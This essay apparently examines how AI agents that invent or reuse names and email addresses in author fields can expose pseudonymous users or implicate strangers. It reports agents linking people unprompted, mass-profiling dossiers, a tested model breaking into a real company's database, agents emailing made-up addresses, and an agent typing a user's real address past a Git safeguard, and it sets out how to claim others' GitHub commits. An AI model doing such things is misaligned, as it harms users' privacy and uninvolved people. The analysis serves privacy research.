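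More candidates made the search a little harder. On Hacker News, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that it would fall to 45% with a million.

### Limits and criticism

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall could be lower in real searches, because people who link their accounts publicly may care less about anonymity, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that someone keeps separate. They still expect similar precision, because they see no reason why a well-calibrated method should make more wrong guesses about ordinary users.

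That may be too hopeful, because precision collapsed for one program that Goga and colleagues tested once there were more candidates with similar names.

Another difficulty is that the candidates may not include the person being sought, although they always did in the tests in the table. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer, a version of their method would still find 9% of those answers at 90% precision.

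However, this estimate is based on only 5,000 searches without a correct answer. To reach 90% precision, the method could make only about one false match per million such searches, and 5,000 searches can't establish a rate that low. A single false match among the 5,000 would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work, including that of Lermen and colleagues, for not systematically testing how results depend on the kind of clue, the wording of the task and what the searcher already knows. They also ask whether agents link people without being asked.

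In one study, agents received pairs of small made-up tables, one of them anonymized, with exactly one person in both. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still identified that person in 70% to 80% of cases. GPT-5 did so in at most 25%, but this rose to 80% to 90% when the user asked it to find anyone in both tables.

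For ordinary requests, an instruction to protect privacy cut the rate to 7% or less for every model, but task completion fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. If agents behave similarly with software projects, a colleague who asked one to compare two programs might learn that Joan wrote both, even if the colleague had never wondered who wrote them.

Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix experiment with 1,000 records. With two inexact ratings per person, GPT-5 found 79.2% of the records, while the original method found 56.0%. Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, so the advantage depended on the model. With eight ratings, all of them found at least 97%.

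### Results from newer models

The models in those experiments are no longer the most capable. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) tested newer ones without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous scientific paper reviews that had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

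Success depended partly on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Lermen and colleagues had already argued that memorization couldn't fully explain their own results, because more reasoning improved them. Joan would be at greater risk if she had published a lot of fan fiction as saltmarsh. A model might then recognize her style in something she wrote under her own name, which would link the two names without any shared identifier.

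*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, describes an agent that investigated consenting volunteers using publicly accessible sources. The agent matched professional investigators on questions about family, relationships and location at one-eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the cost at $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators. It also reports that 89 volunteers read the agent's full dossiers on them and rated their accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average.

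The agent sometimes worked out people's time zones from their Git commits. So a commit can contain a clue about its author even when the author field holds a neutral marker.

### Recognizing the agent that wrote the code

A searcher may also be able to tell which agent someone used. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, studied 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Ghaleb trained a classifier to tell the agents apart using 41 features of the code, commit messages and pull request descriptions. The most useful feature was how often commit messages ran to more than one line.

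The classifier's overall F1 score was 97.2%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When the classifier attributed a pull request to Claude Code, it was right 82% of the time (precision), but it found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests (recall), for an F1 of 67%. The overall score is much higher because it weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex, with an F1 of 99%, submitted 65% of the total. If all five agents counted equally, the average F1 would be about 89%.

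Recognizing the agent can narrow the candidates, but it doesn't identify the user, because many people use the same agent. Suppose 1,000 developers could have written saltmarsh's program, and 50 of them, including Joan, use Claude Code. If an observer correctly recognizes Claude Code's work, the probability that Joan is the author rises from 0.1% to 2%. The observer would need to know which agent each developer uses, though, and many people don't disclose that.

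Ghaleb suggests that the method could detect agents' code in pull requests submitted from people's own accounts, but didn't test this. The classifier has to choose one of the five agents, so it would attribute even code that Joan wrote by hand to one of them. The data is from 2025, so the agents' habits may have changed.

Newer models can do something similar with ordinary text. In Iyyer's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

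### What a filled field adds

The most direct way an unrequested identifier could affect a search is by supplying an exact search term. Lermen and colleagues removed usernames, personal web addresses and the names of GitHub projects from their test profiles because searching for them would have revealed the owner immediately. Ko and colleagues also excluded direct identifiers. Both sets of results therefore show what models can do without such a term, but don't measure how much one would help.

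Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with a person's name and employer and uses each new fact it finds as a keyword for further searches. If such an agent were investigating Joan and found "cvasey_dev" on her invoice program, it could search for that username and find her account on the fan-fiction forum.

Ordinary software can look up a username on many sites. According to *Social-HUMINT* (2026), the lookup tool Sherlock produces many false positives, and analysts have to piece the results together by hand. A language model could read the accounts the tool finds and discard those that clearly belong to strangers, much as in the Reason stage. This combination seems likely to work well, but nobody appears to have tested it on identifiers that agents supplied.

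An invented name that is too common to identify anyone could still be a useful clue after a text-based search. In the Reddit test that split users' histories, the right person was among the 15 closest candidates about 80% of the time. Suppose a search has reduced the possible owners of saltmarsh's program to 15 equally likely people, including Joan. Her invoice program has the same author name as saltmarsh's. The chance of this match was 90% if she wrote both programs and 1% if someone else wrote saltmarsh's.

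The match multiplies the odds that Joan is saltmarsh by 90, which raises the probability from about 7% to 87%. With a million candidates and no text-based search, the same match would raise it to only about 0.009%. Both figures assume that the agent reuses names for Joan, because a match between freshly invented names is normally no evidence of a shared owner.

Because different companies' models tend to produce different names, even a name used only once could help an observer guess which model Joan's agent runs on. Ghaleb's classifier didn't use author names, so it is unknown how much names would add.

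An invented name can also mislead the search. If saltmarsh's program lists Corin Vasey as its author, a searching agent may look for a real Corin Vasey and stop when it finds one. Or it might notice that this person has no connection to programming or fan fiction and ignore the name.

The Netflix method still worked when two of eight facts were wrong because it added up all the evidence. A model that did the same might not be misled by one false name. But an author field appears to state outright who wrote the program, so a model could easily give it more weight than a dozen small clues that point to Joan. None of these studies tested how models weigh a false name against other evidence.

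In at least one real case, agents seem to have misnamed the model they ran on. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, investigated a large group of agents running on Tencent's cloud platform. Some of the agents said they were Claude, but the investigators think they were probably wrong. If so, anyone who believed them would have looked for the operator among the wrong model's users.

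## Who is harmed when an invented identifier points to the wrong person?

An invented identifier can harm people who have never used an agent. If Joan's agent lists "Corin Vasey" as the author of saltmarsh's program, a real Corin Vasey may have to answer for a program they have never seen. Joan can suffer too, for example if another user's agent invents the same name for a program that turns out to be malicious. Who suffers depends on the kind of false link:

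| False link | Example | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Two users get the same invented name | Joan's agent and a stranger's agent both write "Corin Vasey" | Either user, through blame for the other's work |
| A real person has the invented name | Readers take saltmarsh for a Corin Vasey they find online | The real Corin Vasey |
| A real person owns the invented address or username | Mail about Joan's program goes to a stranger's inbox | The stranger, who gets the mail, and Joan, who doesn't |

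No study appears to have counted how often agents cause any of these links. But people have mistaken filler values for facts since at least the 1930s, and some of those cases are well documented.

### Two users with the same value

The Volo Museum near Chicago has a replica of the talking car from the television series *Knight Rider*. The replica hasn't moved from its exhibit in years, but in spring 2026 New York City sent the museum a $50 ticket for driving at 36 mph in a 25 mph zone in Brooklyn. Fortune (2026) reports that the camera had photographed another black Trans Am with the California plate KNIGHT, which was used on the show and is also on the museum's unregistered car. City records connect the plate to five other unpaid violations since late 2024.

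Two agents running on the same model could invent the same name and cause similar confusion. Someone looking for a person to blame may not know that such a match proves little.

A made-up value can cause trouble even if it belongs to nobody. In 1940, the US Social Security Board published a pamphlet showing a sample card with the made-up number 219-09-9999. *Purse Numbers Pose Problem*, a 1962 article in the Social Security Administration's staff magazine, describes a woman in Provo, Utah, who was upset that her last employer had refused to accept this number as hers. She explained that she had needed a number, and this one was as good as any. An agent that has to fill in a required field could easily choose a value for the same reason.

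People were using at least a dozen sample numbers as if they were real. The agency couldn't credit earnings reported under these numbers to anyone, so it held the earnings in suspense until it could connect them to a worker's actual number. Workers who used a sample number therefore risked losing credit for their earnings.

### When a real person already has the value

One of those sample numbers, 078-05-1120, belonged to Hilda Schrader Whitcher, a secretary at the wallet manufacturer E. H. Ferree. In 1938, the company put a sample card in its wallets to show that a Social Security card would fit. The vice president she worked for decided to use her real number on it, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*. Woolworth and other department stores sold the wallets all over the country. The sample was half the size of a real card, printed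 in red and marked "specimen", but many buyers adopted the number as their own. In 1943, the peak year, 5,755 people were using it, and more than 40,000 reported it as theirs over the years.

The agency voided the number, gave Whitcher a new one and told the public to stop using the old one. According to the staff magazine, she got her new number in 1941, so misuse of the old one peaked two years after she gave it up. Twelve people were still using it in 1977. It was mostly a nuisance for Whitcher, although the FBI came to ask her why so many people had her number.

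A model can spread a name as widely as the wallets spread that number. The effect on each real person with the name is worst when models use it often and few people have it. Suppose a model writes the same name in 10,000 author fields. If 2,000 real people have that name, there are five misleading records for each of them. If only one person has it, all 10,000 records point to that person.

People who see their own name in a model's output may also wonder how the model got it. Voss, who found that Claude named every software developer Marcus Chen, had noticed earlier that Claude kept suggesting the surname Voss for characters. Voss first suspected that Claude somehow had access to the author's name, but a quick web search showed that other people often got "Voss" too.

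The clue was weak, because in the later test Claude gave 40 of 100 spaceship pilots the surname Voss. Even if Claude had known the author's surname and always used it, it would have been only 2.5 times as likely to name a pilot Voss, which is about 1.3 bits of evidence. But Voss had other people's results to compare. A real Corin Vasey who found that name on saltmarsh's program would probably have no such results, and might reasonably suspect impersonation.

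Even a value that means "nothing" can be someone's real identifier. A security researcher known as Droogie registered the California license plate NULL, a word programmers use for a missing value, hoping that computers would treat any tickets as incomplete. Tsui reports in *California Man's Plot to Avoid Tickets With 'NULL' Vanity Plate* that the first year was uneventful, but soon after Droogie got a parking ticket, he received thousands of dollars' worth of other people's tickets.

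A private company kept the database of unpaid tickets, and its software treated a missing plate the same as a plate that read NULL. Once the parking ticket had linked NULL to Droogie's address, the system sent him every ticket that lacked a valid plate. The Irish Times puts the total at $12,049.

The company canceled those fines but didn't fix the software, and the system soon showed another $6,000 in tickets. The police and the state's motor vehicle department both told Droogie to change his plate, but he refused because he had done nothing wrong. Schneier (2019) notes in *License Plate "NULL"* that drivers with plates such as NOPLATE, NO TAG and XXXXXXX had run into similar problems before.

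Neutral markers can also point to the wrong person. "Author not given" is safe because nobody has that name, but "unspecified-user" is unsafe as a username on any site where someone can register it.

### Visits to a Kansas farm

When an invented value is a working address, the owner can receive whatever people send there. The best-known case involves a physical location chosen by MaxMind, a Massachusetts company. MaxMind sells data on where internet-connected devices are, based on their IP addresses (the numbers that identify them online). In 2002, it needed a location for IP addresses it could trace only to the United States. It wanted the center of the country but chose simpler coordinates, 38°N, 97°W, which are in the front yard of a farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas, two hours from the true center.

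By 2016, more than 600 million IP addresses pointed to the house, and 5,000 companies used MaxMind's data. The Week's *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell* describes the consequences for the owner, Joyce Taylor, and her tenants. Their visitors included FBI agents, tax collectors, police looking for runaway children, and ambulance crews looking for suicidal veterans. Strangers accused the residents of fraud and posted their names and address online. The county sheriff eventually put up a sign telling visitors to stay away and call him instead.

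James and Theresa Arnold rented the house from May 2011 and later sued MaxMind. In their complaint, as the federal district court in Kansas summarized it in *Arnold v. MaxMind, Inc.* (2016), they alleged that sheriff's deputies came looking for a stolen truck within a week of the move.

MaxMind's co-founder replied that the company had always advertised its data as accurate to a city or ZIP code, never to a household. But coordinates look equally exact whether they stand for a house or a whole country, and people who looked up a scammer's address didn't know about the default. Similarly, a reader can't tell from an author field whether a person typed "Corin Vasey" or a model made it up.

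MaxMind moved its default locations into bodies of water after a reporter told it about the farm. But its customers had their own copies of the data, and some updated them only every few months.

The same reporter obtained a list of thousands of other homes with suspiciously many IP addresses and, with a colleague, called dozens of them. Many residents had noticed nothing, apparently because nobody had yet used the addresses attached to their homes for anything that would bring visitors. A false link in an author field can likewise go unnoticed for years and start to matter only when somebody has a reason to look for the author.

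### Credit for a stranger on GitHub

GitHub credits commits by email address, so an invented address can give a stranger credit for Joan's code. This already happens to people who type a filler address themselves. In a 2021 forum thread, *UNKNOWN USER committed to my project*, a user asked why GitHub credited their commits to "ich123". They had set their address to me@me.com, which ich123 had registered. GitHub advises such users to change the address in their settings, but this corrects only later commits.

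*Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) examines how attackers could exploit this system. An attacker can put a trusted developer's address on malicious code, or make a suspicious project look respectable by adding commits in a famous developer's name. GitHub doesn't notify the people whose addresses appear. If Joan's agent happened to invent an address that belonged to a GitHub user, that user could become the public author of her fan-fiction program without hearing about it.

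An attacker can also do the reverse and take credit for someone else's commits. GitHub verifies a user's primary email address but lets users add others without proving that they own them. Someone can therefore claim an unregistered address that appears in old commits, and GitHub will credit those commits to their account. GitHub sends a message to the address, but the message tells recipients to ignore it if they didn't add the address. If they ignore it, the claim stands, and nobody else can register the address without help from GitHub's support team.

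In *Misattributed authorship in commit log here on Github* (2016), developers discuss how GitHub had credited all the commits of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, to an unrelated account called "saracen". Project maintainer laanwj complained that anyone could claim any email address and that the project could not undo the connection.

Holtgrave and colleagues examined almost 26 million commits in 50,328 widely used projects and found that about 3 million weren't linked to any account. They report that attackers could claim 573,043 addresses. The real number is probably lower, because they give the same figure for all the valid addresses in their data, and many of those must already belong to accounts. They also found 4,107 unregistered domains. Anyone who bought one could receive mail at its addresses and claim the commits that use them. An agent that makes up a domain for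 Joan's email address creates the same opportunity.

False credit is hard to detect because honest projects produce similar records. Of the 7,546 projects whose recent uploads the researchers could see, 85.9% had at least one commit whose author, committer and uploader weren't all the same account. That figure is an upper limit on the projects at risk, since code review and automated programs also produce such commits. In *Who's Pushing the Code*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked at 12.5 million commits and likewise concluded that GitHub treats impersonation the same way as normal collaboration.

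Developers can sign commits cryptographically to show who made them, but 95.4% of the users in the study by Holtgrave and colleagues had never done so. Signing commits also wouldn't stop an agent from writing an invented address in the author field of an unsigned one.

### Agents that invented working addresses

Agents have invented addresses and accounts in real use, but no published case clearly shows one reaching a stranger. In an Anthropic experiment, a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop and for a time told customers to pay a Venmo account it had hallucinated. Anthropic doesn't say whether the account existed. If it did, its owner could have received the customers' money.

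A larger case comes from AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and a group chat. In a November 2025 report for AI Village, quoted by Willison, Shoshannah Tekofsky wrote that the project's Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. The agents had made up most of the addresses. Tekofsky considered this lucky, since the emails were full of errors and messages to nonexistent addresses reach nobody.

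That protection depends on the address being unusual. An address that an agent builds from a common name at a popular mail provider is much more likely to match a real inbox. In the job application test by Cheong and colleagues, some agents guessed the applicant's email address. An employer's reply, with details of the application, could have gone to a stranger as a result.

The consequences can be worse when an agent acts on a name. In *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*, Freestone (2026) describes how staff at Irregular gave a fictional company a name that matched a real domain, and a model under test then broke into the real company's database. People chose that name, but an agent could make the same mistake.

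### The GDPR's accuracy principle

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

Accuracy depends on what the data is for. In the *Nowak* case (2017), the EU's Court of Justice explained that a candidate's wrong exam answers aren't inaccurate data, because the exam exists to record what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, MaxMind's default point might be accurate enough to identify a country but not a house. An author field records who wrote something, so a made-up name in it is hard to defend as accurate.

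It is less clear that the name counts as the real Corin Vasey's personal data, since the agent had nobody in mind. Under *Nowak*, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. If an employer rejects the real Corin Vasey because of saltmarsh's program, the name has clearly affected that person. But the person must also be identifiable. EU data protection authorities advised in 2007 that a very common surname won't single someone out in a whole country but may in a classroom. No court appears to have decided the question for a name that an agent invented.

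Responsibility is also open to dispute. The duty falls on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. That could be the website that displays the name, the company that provides the agent, or Joan. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but Joan could still be responsible, even though she never saw the name. The Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003), under an earlier law, that publishing information about people on the open internet isn't purely personal.

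Another dispute is whether language models themselves store personal data. In 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure and OpenAI said it couldn't correct the error inside the model. Hamburg's data protection authority argued that year that language models don't store personal data, while the European Data Protection Board said that it depends on the model. The dispute matters less when an agent fills in a field with a false name, because someone can edit the record, although a name in Git's history is much harder to remove.

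Correcting the author field to Joan's legal name would reveal that she is saltmarsh. The real Corin Vasey only needs their own name removed, so deleting it or replacing it with "author not given" would protect them both.

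## What should an agent do with a blank name field?

An agent should leave a name field blank if it can, and enter a neutral marker if the field needs a value. It should usually ask the user before publishing anything that would be hard to correct, and it should almost never make up a plausible person. No study appears to have compared how these choices affect users, so this advice is based on how identities become linked and on rules that companies and software projects wrote for broader purposes.

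| Choice | What a reader of the record learns | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it blank | That there is no name | The form or program rejects an empty field |
| Ask the user | Only what the user decides to give | Nobody is there to answer, or the user no longer reads the questions |
| Enter a neutral marker | That the name is missing | The field needs a true name or a working address, or the marker has unusual wording |
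| Generate a random value for one use | Almost nothing | The agent reuses the value, or the user needs it later and can't find it |
| Guess and tell the user | Whatever the guess contains | The record is public before the user reads the message |

### Leaving the field blank

A blank name field gives no evidence of who owns a record, and it can't point to a stranger. Anthropic gave earlier Claude models an instruction for tool calls that favored leaving optional fields blank. It told the model to ask for missing required values, but not to make up or ask about optional ones. It is unclear whether current models still get this instruction. The instruction also covers only the fields in a tool's schema, while many name fields are in settings files or on websites.

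Sometimes other software fills in what the agent leaves blank. Git, for example, may guess an email address. A Git setting called user.useConfigOnly prevents this. It is off by default, and Joan can turn it on for all her projects with one command:

`git config --global user.useConfigOnly true`

Git then takes names and email addresses only from its settings. If it finds no address there, it refuses to save the commit.

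The setting only stops Git from guessing an address. If Joan's work address is in her computer's general settings, Git will still put it in the fan-fiction program. She also has to remove it from the general settings and set an address in each project, as Git's documentation suggests for people who use different addresses for different projects. She could also have Git choose the address by folder, so that everything in her fan-fiction folder gets saltmarsh's address.

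An agent can still get around the setting by typing an address into the command, as Claude Code reportedly did in the ten commits with a user's real address. It might also respond to Git's error by making up an address. The setting works best if Joan also tells the agent to report that error to her.

### Asking the user

Only the user knows which name belongs in which project, so asking is the most reliable way to get the right one. Amazon Bedrock has a setting that lets an agent ask for a missing parameter, and Anthropic's older instruction was to ask whenever a required value was missing.

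A poorly worded question can still lead to a bad link. Suppose the agent asks Joan, "Shall I use jpetrie@ followed by your employer's domain as the author address?" She is busy and the address is hers, so she agrees. The agent would do better to tell her that the author field will be public and hard to change later, offer to leave her name out, and ask whether it may use her answer elsewhere. If it doesn't ask about reuse, it could save "saltmarsh" as Joan's username and enter it in her invoice program.

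### Neutral markers and reserved domains

In a text field, "author not given" is enough. An email field usually needs something that looks like an address, and an invented one could belong to somebody. Eastlake and Panitz dealt with a similar problem in RFC 2606, a 1999 internet standards document that reserves certain domain names so that nobody can register them for ordinary use:

- **example.com, example.net and example.org** are for examples.
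- **Names ending in .example** are for documentation.
- **Names ending in .test** are for testing software.
- **Names ending in .invalid** are for addresses that should obviously not work.
- **Names ending in .localhost** refer to the user's own computer.

Joan's mail can't reach a stranger through an address such as author-not-given@example.invalid. A human reader can also see that this address is a placeholder, which isn't clear with me@me.com. However, some websites check whether an address's domain exists and will reject this one.

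A reserved domain makes only the part after the @ neutral. Golubić's accidental address, kgolubic@example.com, was at a reserved domain but still contained a login name. GitHub also lets users claim addresses without proving that they own them, so unless it blocks reserved domains, someone could claim a popular marker address and get credit for every commit that contains it.

GitHub's no-reply addresses look similar, but they identify the owner's GitHub account while hiding their real email address. They normally consist of an account number, a plus sign, the username and "@users.noreply.github.com". Saltmarsh's no-reply address is a good choice for the fan-fiction program if Joan wants credit under that name. The no-reply address of her work account would link the program to her almost as directly as her work email would.

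GitHub can also block uploads that would expose a private address, but it checks for addresses registered to the user's own account. Joan's work address shouldn't be registered to saltmarsh's account, so the check wouldn't catch it if she uploaded from there.

### Why a shared marker links less than a unique name

Suppose an observer has one of Joan's projects and knows that her other project is among a million candidates. Her agent put the same value in both author fields. If 100,000 of the candidates contain that value, each of those has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being Joan's. That is ten times the 1 in a million chance it had before the observer looked at the field, but still tiny.

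| Candidates with the same value | Chance that a given one is Joan's |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 100% |

A common marker might be in the first row. A rare name that the agent used in both projects would be in the last row, though it may look more private than a marker because it contains no information about Joan.

A marker therefore protects users only if many people's agents use the same one. An agent that writes its own phrase, such as "the author prefers to remain unnamed at present", could put Joan in the second row or even the third. Agent developers could prevent this by agreeing on one wording. Agreeing would matter more than which wording they chose, as long as it didn't look like a name.

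A shared marker can still mislead a careless linker, as placeholder names in Git commits have done. But a linker can ignore one known marker more safely than it can ignore a realistic name.

### Random values for one use

Some fields, such as the username for a new account, need a value that nobody else has. A marker like "unspecified-user" won't work there because only one person can register it. The agent can instead generate a random string, use it once and give it to the user.

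The string should come from a random generator, not from the model, because models repeat even their random-looking strings. Twelve characters, each drawn at random from the 26 lowercase letters and 10 digits, allow 36¹² combinations, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸. If agents generated a billion such usernames, the chance that at least two of them matched would be about 10%.

Email relay services apply the same idea to addresses. Apple's Hide My Email, for instance, creates a random address for an app or website and forwards the mail to the user's real inbox. The recipient can reply to Joan but can't use the address to find her other accounts, as long as she uses a new address for each one.

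Random values fail when a user needs continuity. If each of saltmarsh's commits had a different random author, readers would think dozens of people had worked on the program, and Joan would get no credit as saltmarsh. She could also lose access to an account if the agent didn't give her the username, so the agent has to record it somewhere. It could save the username in the site's entry in Joan's password manager, since an agent that keeps usernames in a general memory is more likely to reuse them on other sites.

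### Guessing and telling the user

Guessing lets the agent keep working and the user correct the result, so it suits values that are easy to change. If Joan asks for a draft letter and gives no date, the agent can use today's date and tell her.

An author name is just as easy to change while it is only on Joan's computer. After a release, the message "I listed Corin Vasey as the author, let me know if you'd like to change this" may arrive too late, since other people may already have copies. Readers of the program also don't see the message and will take Corin Vasey for a real person.

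The agent can avoid both problems by telling her before it publishes. But if it is going to tell her anyway, it might as well use a marker and ask for the name, because she is more likely to overlook a plausible guess.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The latest version is from October 29, 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no later one as of November 24.

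The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier supports both filling in a blank and asking. It tells the model to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. If a request is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a "safe guess", state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. When it acts as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should be more cautious and try to minimize the expected harm from mistakes that can't be undone.

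That version also describes a "scope of autonomy", an agreement about what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants an assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant first sends a list of its plans, including its assumption that the user prefers nonstop flights and a proposed budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. An agent could handle names the same way, by including the author name and address for Joan's release in the list of things she needs to approve.

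The Spec's rules on side effects come closest to covering public records. OpenAI lists editing outside documents and sending sensitive user data in web requests as side effects, and says the model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to users or other people. An invented author is a poor choice by that standard, because the name can be hard to remove and can cause trouble for a real person who shares it. This conclusion is inferred from the general rule, though, and the Spec's own examples involve deleting emails and exposing a Social Security number.

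In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that when instructions leave something out, it expects an agent to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". For Joan's release, filling in details might favor entering an author, but controlling side effects might favor leaving one out.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec reorganized it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also expanded the guidance on side effects. But a changelog entry quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) makes controlling and communicating side effects a "user-level principle", which users can explicitly override. It had been a root-level rule, which nobody can override. Mowshowitz regrets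 the change, but reports that Claude Opus didn't think it would make a practical difference, given what users could already do.

A new part of the Spec on context applies more directly to derived and carried-over identifiers. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes its rule that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". An agent that finds Joan's work address in her settings would need a reason beyond its availability to enter it in the fan-fiction program.

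Cornelißen describes several other rules that would help Joan:

- The model shouldn't save a request from one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. An agent following this rule wouldn't record "cvasey_dev" as Joan's username for every site.
- It should keep track of what the user said and what it only inferred. A username that the agent made up is neither, so a note about it should say where it came from.
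- When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. In the Spec's example, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user first if the bank details have changed.

The Spec also calls for "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable in one setting may be out of place in another. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message mustn't reveal the pregnancy she mentioned in an earlier conversation.

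None of these provisions specifically addresses invented names or linkability. If Joan told her agent that she is saltmarsh and the agent mentioned this in the invoice program, that would clearly violate contextual integrity. A model might not apply the idea to "cvasey_dev", because the username isn't private in itself and reveals something only when it appears in two places. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

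### What Anthropic tells its models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment than on detailed rules. Under it, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, respect standards that users haven't stated, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. A blank author field counts as ambiguous only if Claude notices that the name matters.

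The constitution says that waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time. It suggests finding a way to put the question to a person while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. It also says the best time to pause is usually just before a potentially destructive action. Publishing a name resembles such an action because Joan may be unable to take it back.

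The constitution lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh and sets strict standards of honesty, including toward people other than the user, but it has no rule about invented names or linkability. Its honesty standards don't clearly cover an invented author name, because the agent may not intend to deceive anyone, even though readers of the author field will form a false belief.

### When a question is worth the interruption

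Both companies want their models to ask about some things and not others. A simple rule makes the tradeoff explicit. Let p be the chance that filling in the field will cause a harmful link, L the cost of that link, and C the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask if

p × L > C

Equivalently, if p is greater than C/L, the agent should ask. If a question takes $1 worth of Joan's time and attention, and she would pay $5,000 to keep her colleagues from learning that she is saltmarsh, then a risk above 1 in 5,000 justifies asking. These figures and the ones below are assumptions, since nobody appears to have measured them.

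The rule assumes that asking removes the risk. If some risk would remain, p should be the amount by which asking reduces it. The agent should also compare asking with the best alternative, which is often a marker, and count any other drawbacks of that alternative.

Suppose the agent makes a public commit to the fan-fiction program using the address in Git's general settings, and there is a 5% chance that a colleague will see it and connect the user to the program. The expected cost is 5% of $5,000, or $250, so the agent clearly shouldn't use that address without asking.

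A neutral marker might reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, for an expected cost of 50 cents. If that risk were the only concern, the agent should use the marker and not bother Joan. But she may want credit as saltmarsh. If there is a 50% chance that she does, and she would need $20 worth of effort to correct the author name afterward, the marker's expected cost rises by $10, which makes asking the better choice.

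Now suppose the agent is testing whether the invoice program saves customer names correctly. It creates a sample customer in a temporary folder, runs the test and deletes the folder. If the chance of a harmful link is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost of that harm is 5 cents, and asking would cost 20 times as much as it could save.

| Task | Value | Expected cost of a link | Other expected costs | Better than a $1 question? |
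|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public commit under a pseudonym | Address from Git's settings | $250 | None assumed | No |
| Public commit under a pseudonym | Neutral marker | $0.50 | $10 | No |
| Throwaway local test | Neutral marker | $0.05 | None | Yes |

The agent should still use a marker in the test, because a marker takes no more effort than an invented customer and will do less harm if the folder ever becomes public.

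An agent often doesn't know that a user has a pseudonym to protect. Suppose 1 in 100 users who publish a project like this want to keep it separate from their other work, and the other figures are the same as for Joan. Using Git's general address then has an expected cost of $2.50 per user, which still justifies asking. If only 1 in 1,000 users want this, the expected cost is 25 cents, which doesn't justify asking on its own. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about the default for ordinary users. An agent has much more reason to ask if it sees a pseudonym in the project's files, or a different name on the account it is about to publish from.

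The agent can lower the cost of asking by choosing when to ask. It can save commits on Joan's computer with a marker in the name field and ask only when she is about to publish. If she gives a name, the agent rewrites the commits before anyone else has a copy. One answer can also cover a whole project, so a question that costs $1 comes to 2 cents per commit over 50 commits.

L has to include harm to other people. Joan may not care that her program lists Corin Vasey as its author, but the real Corin Vasey might. Joan's permission to "just put something" is a good reason to use a marker without asking again, but not to invent a person.

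### The case for filling in the field

The best argument for filling in blanks comes from unattended work. If Joan starts a task at 11 p.m. and the agent stops at 11:05 to ask for an author name, she wakes up to find almost nothing done. She has lost a night's work rather than $1, so under the rule the agent should carry on unless the expected harm is very large.

That is a reason to avoid waiting, but the agent can do so without making up a name. It can enter a marker, finish everything that doesn't depend on the name, and leave the release for the morning. It can also look for name fields before it starts, while Joan is still there to answer. Occasionally neither will work, for example if a program must be public by midnight and its website rejects markers. Joan could prevent this by giving the agent a fallback name in advance.

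OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that frequent requests to confirm trivial steps could train users to approve everything automatically. An agent that asks about the author of every test file might therefore get a careless yes when it asks about a public release. This is a serious objection to always asking, but a weaker one to asking only before something becomes public, and it supports using blanks and markers everywhere else.

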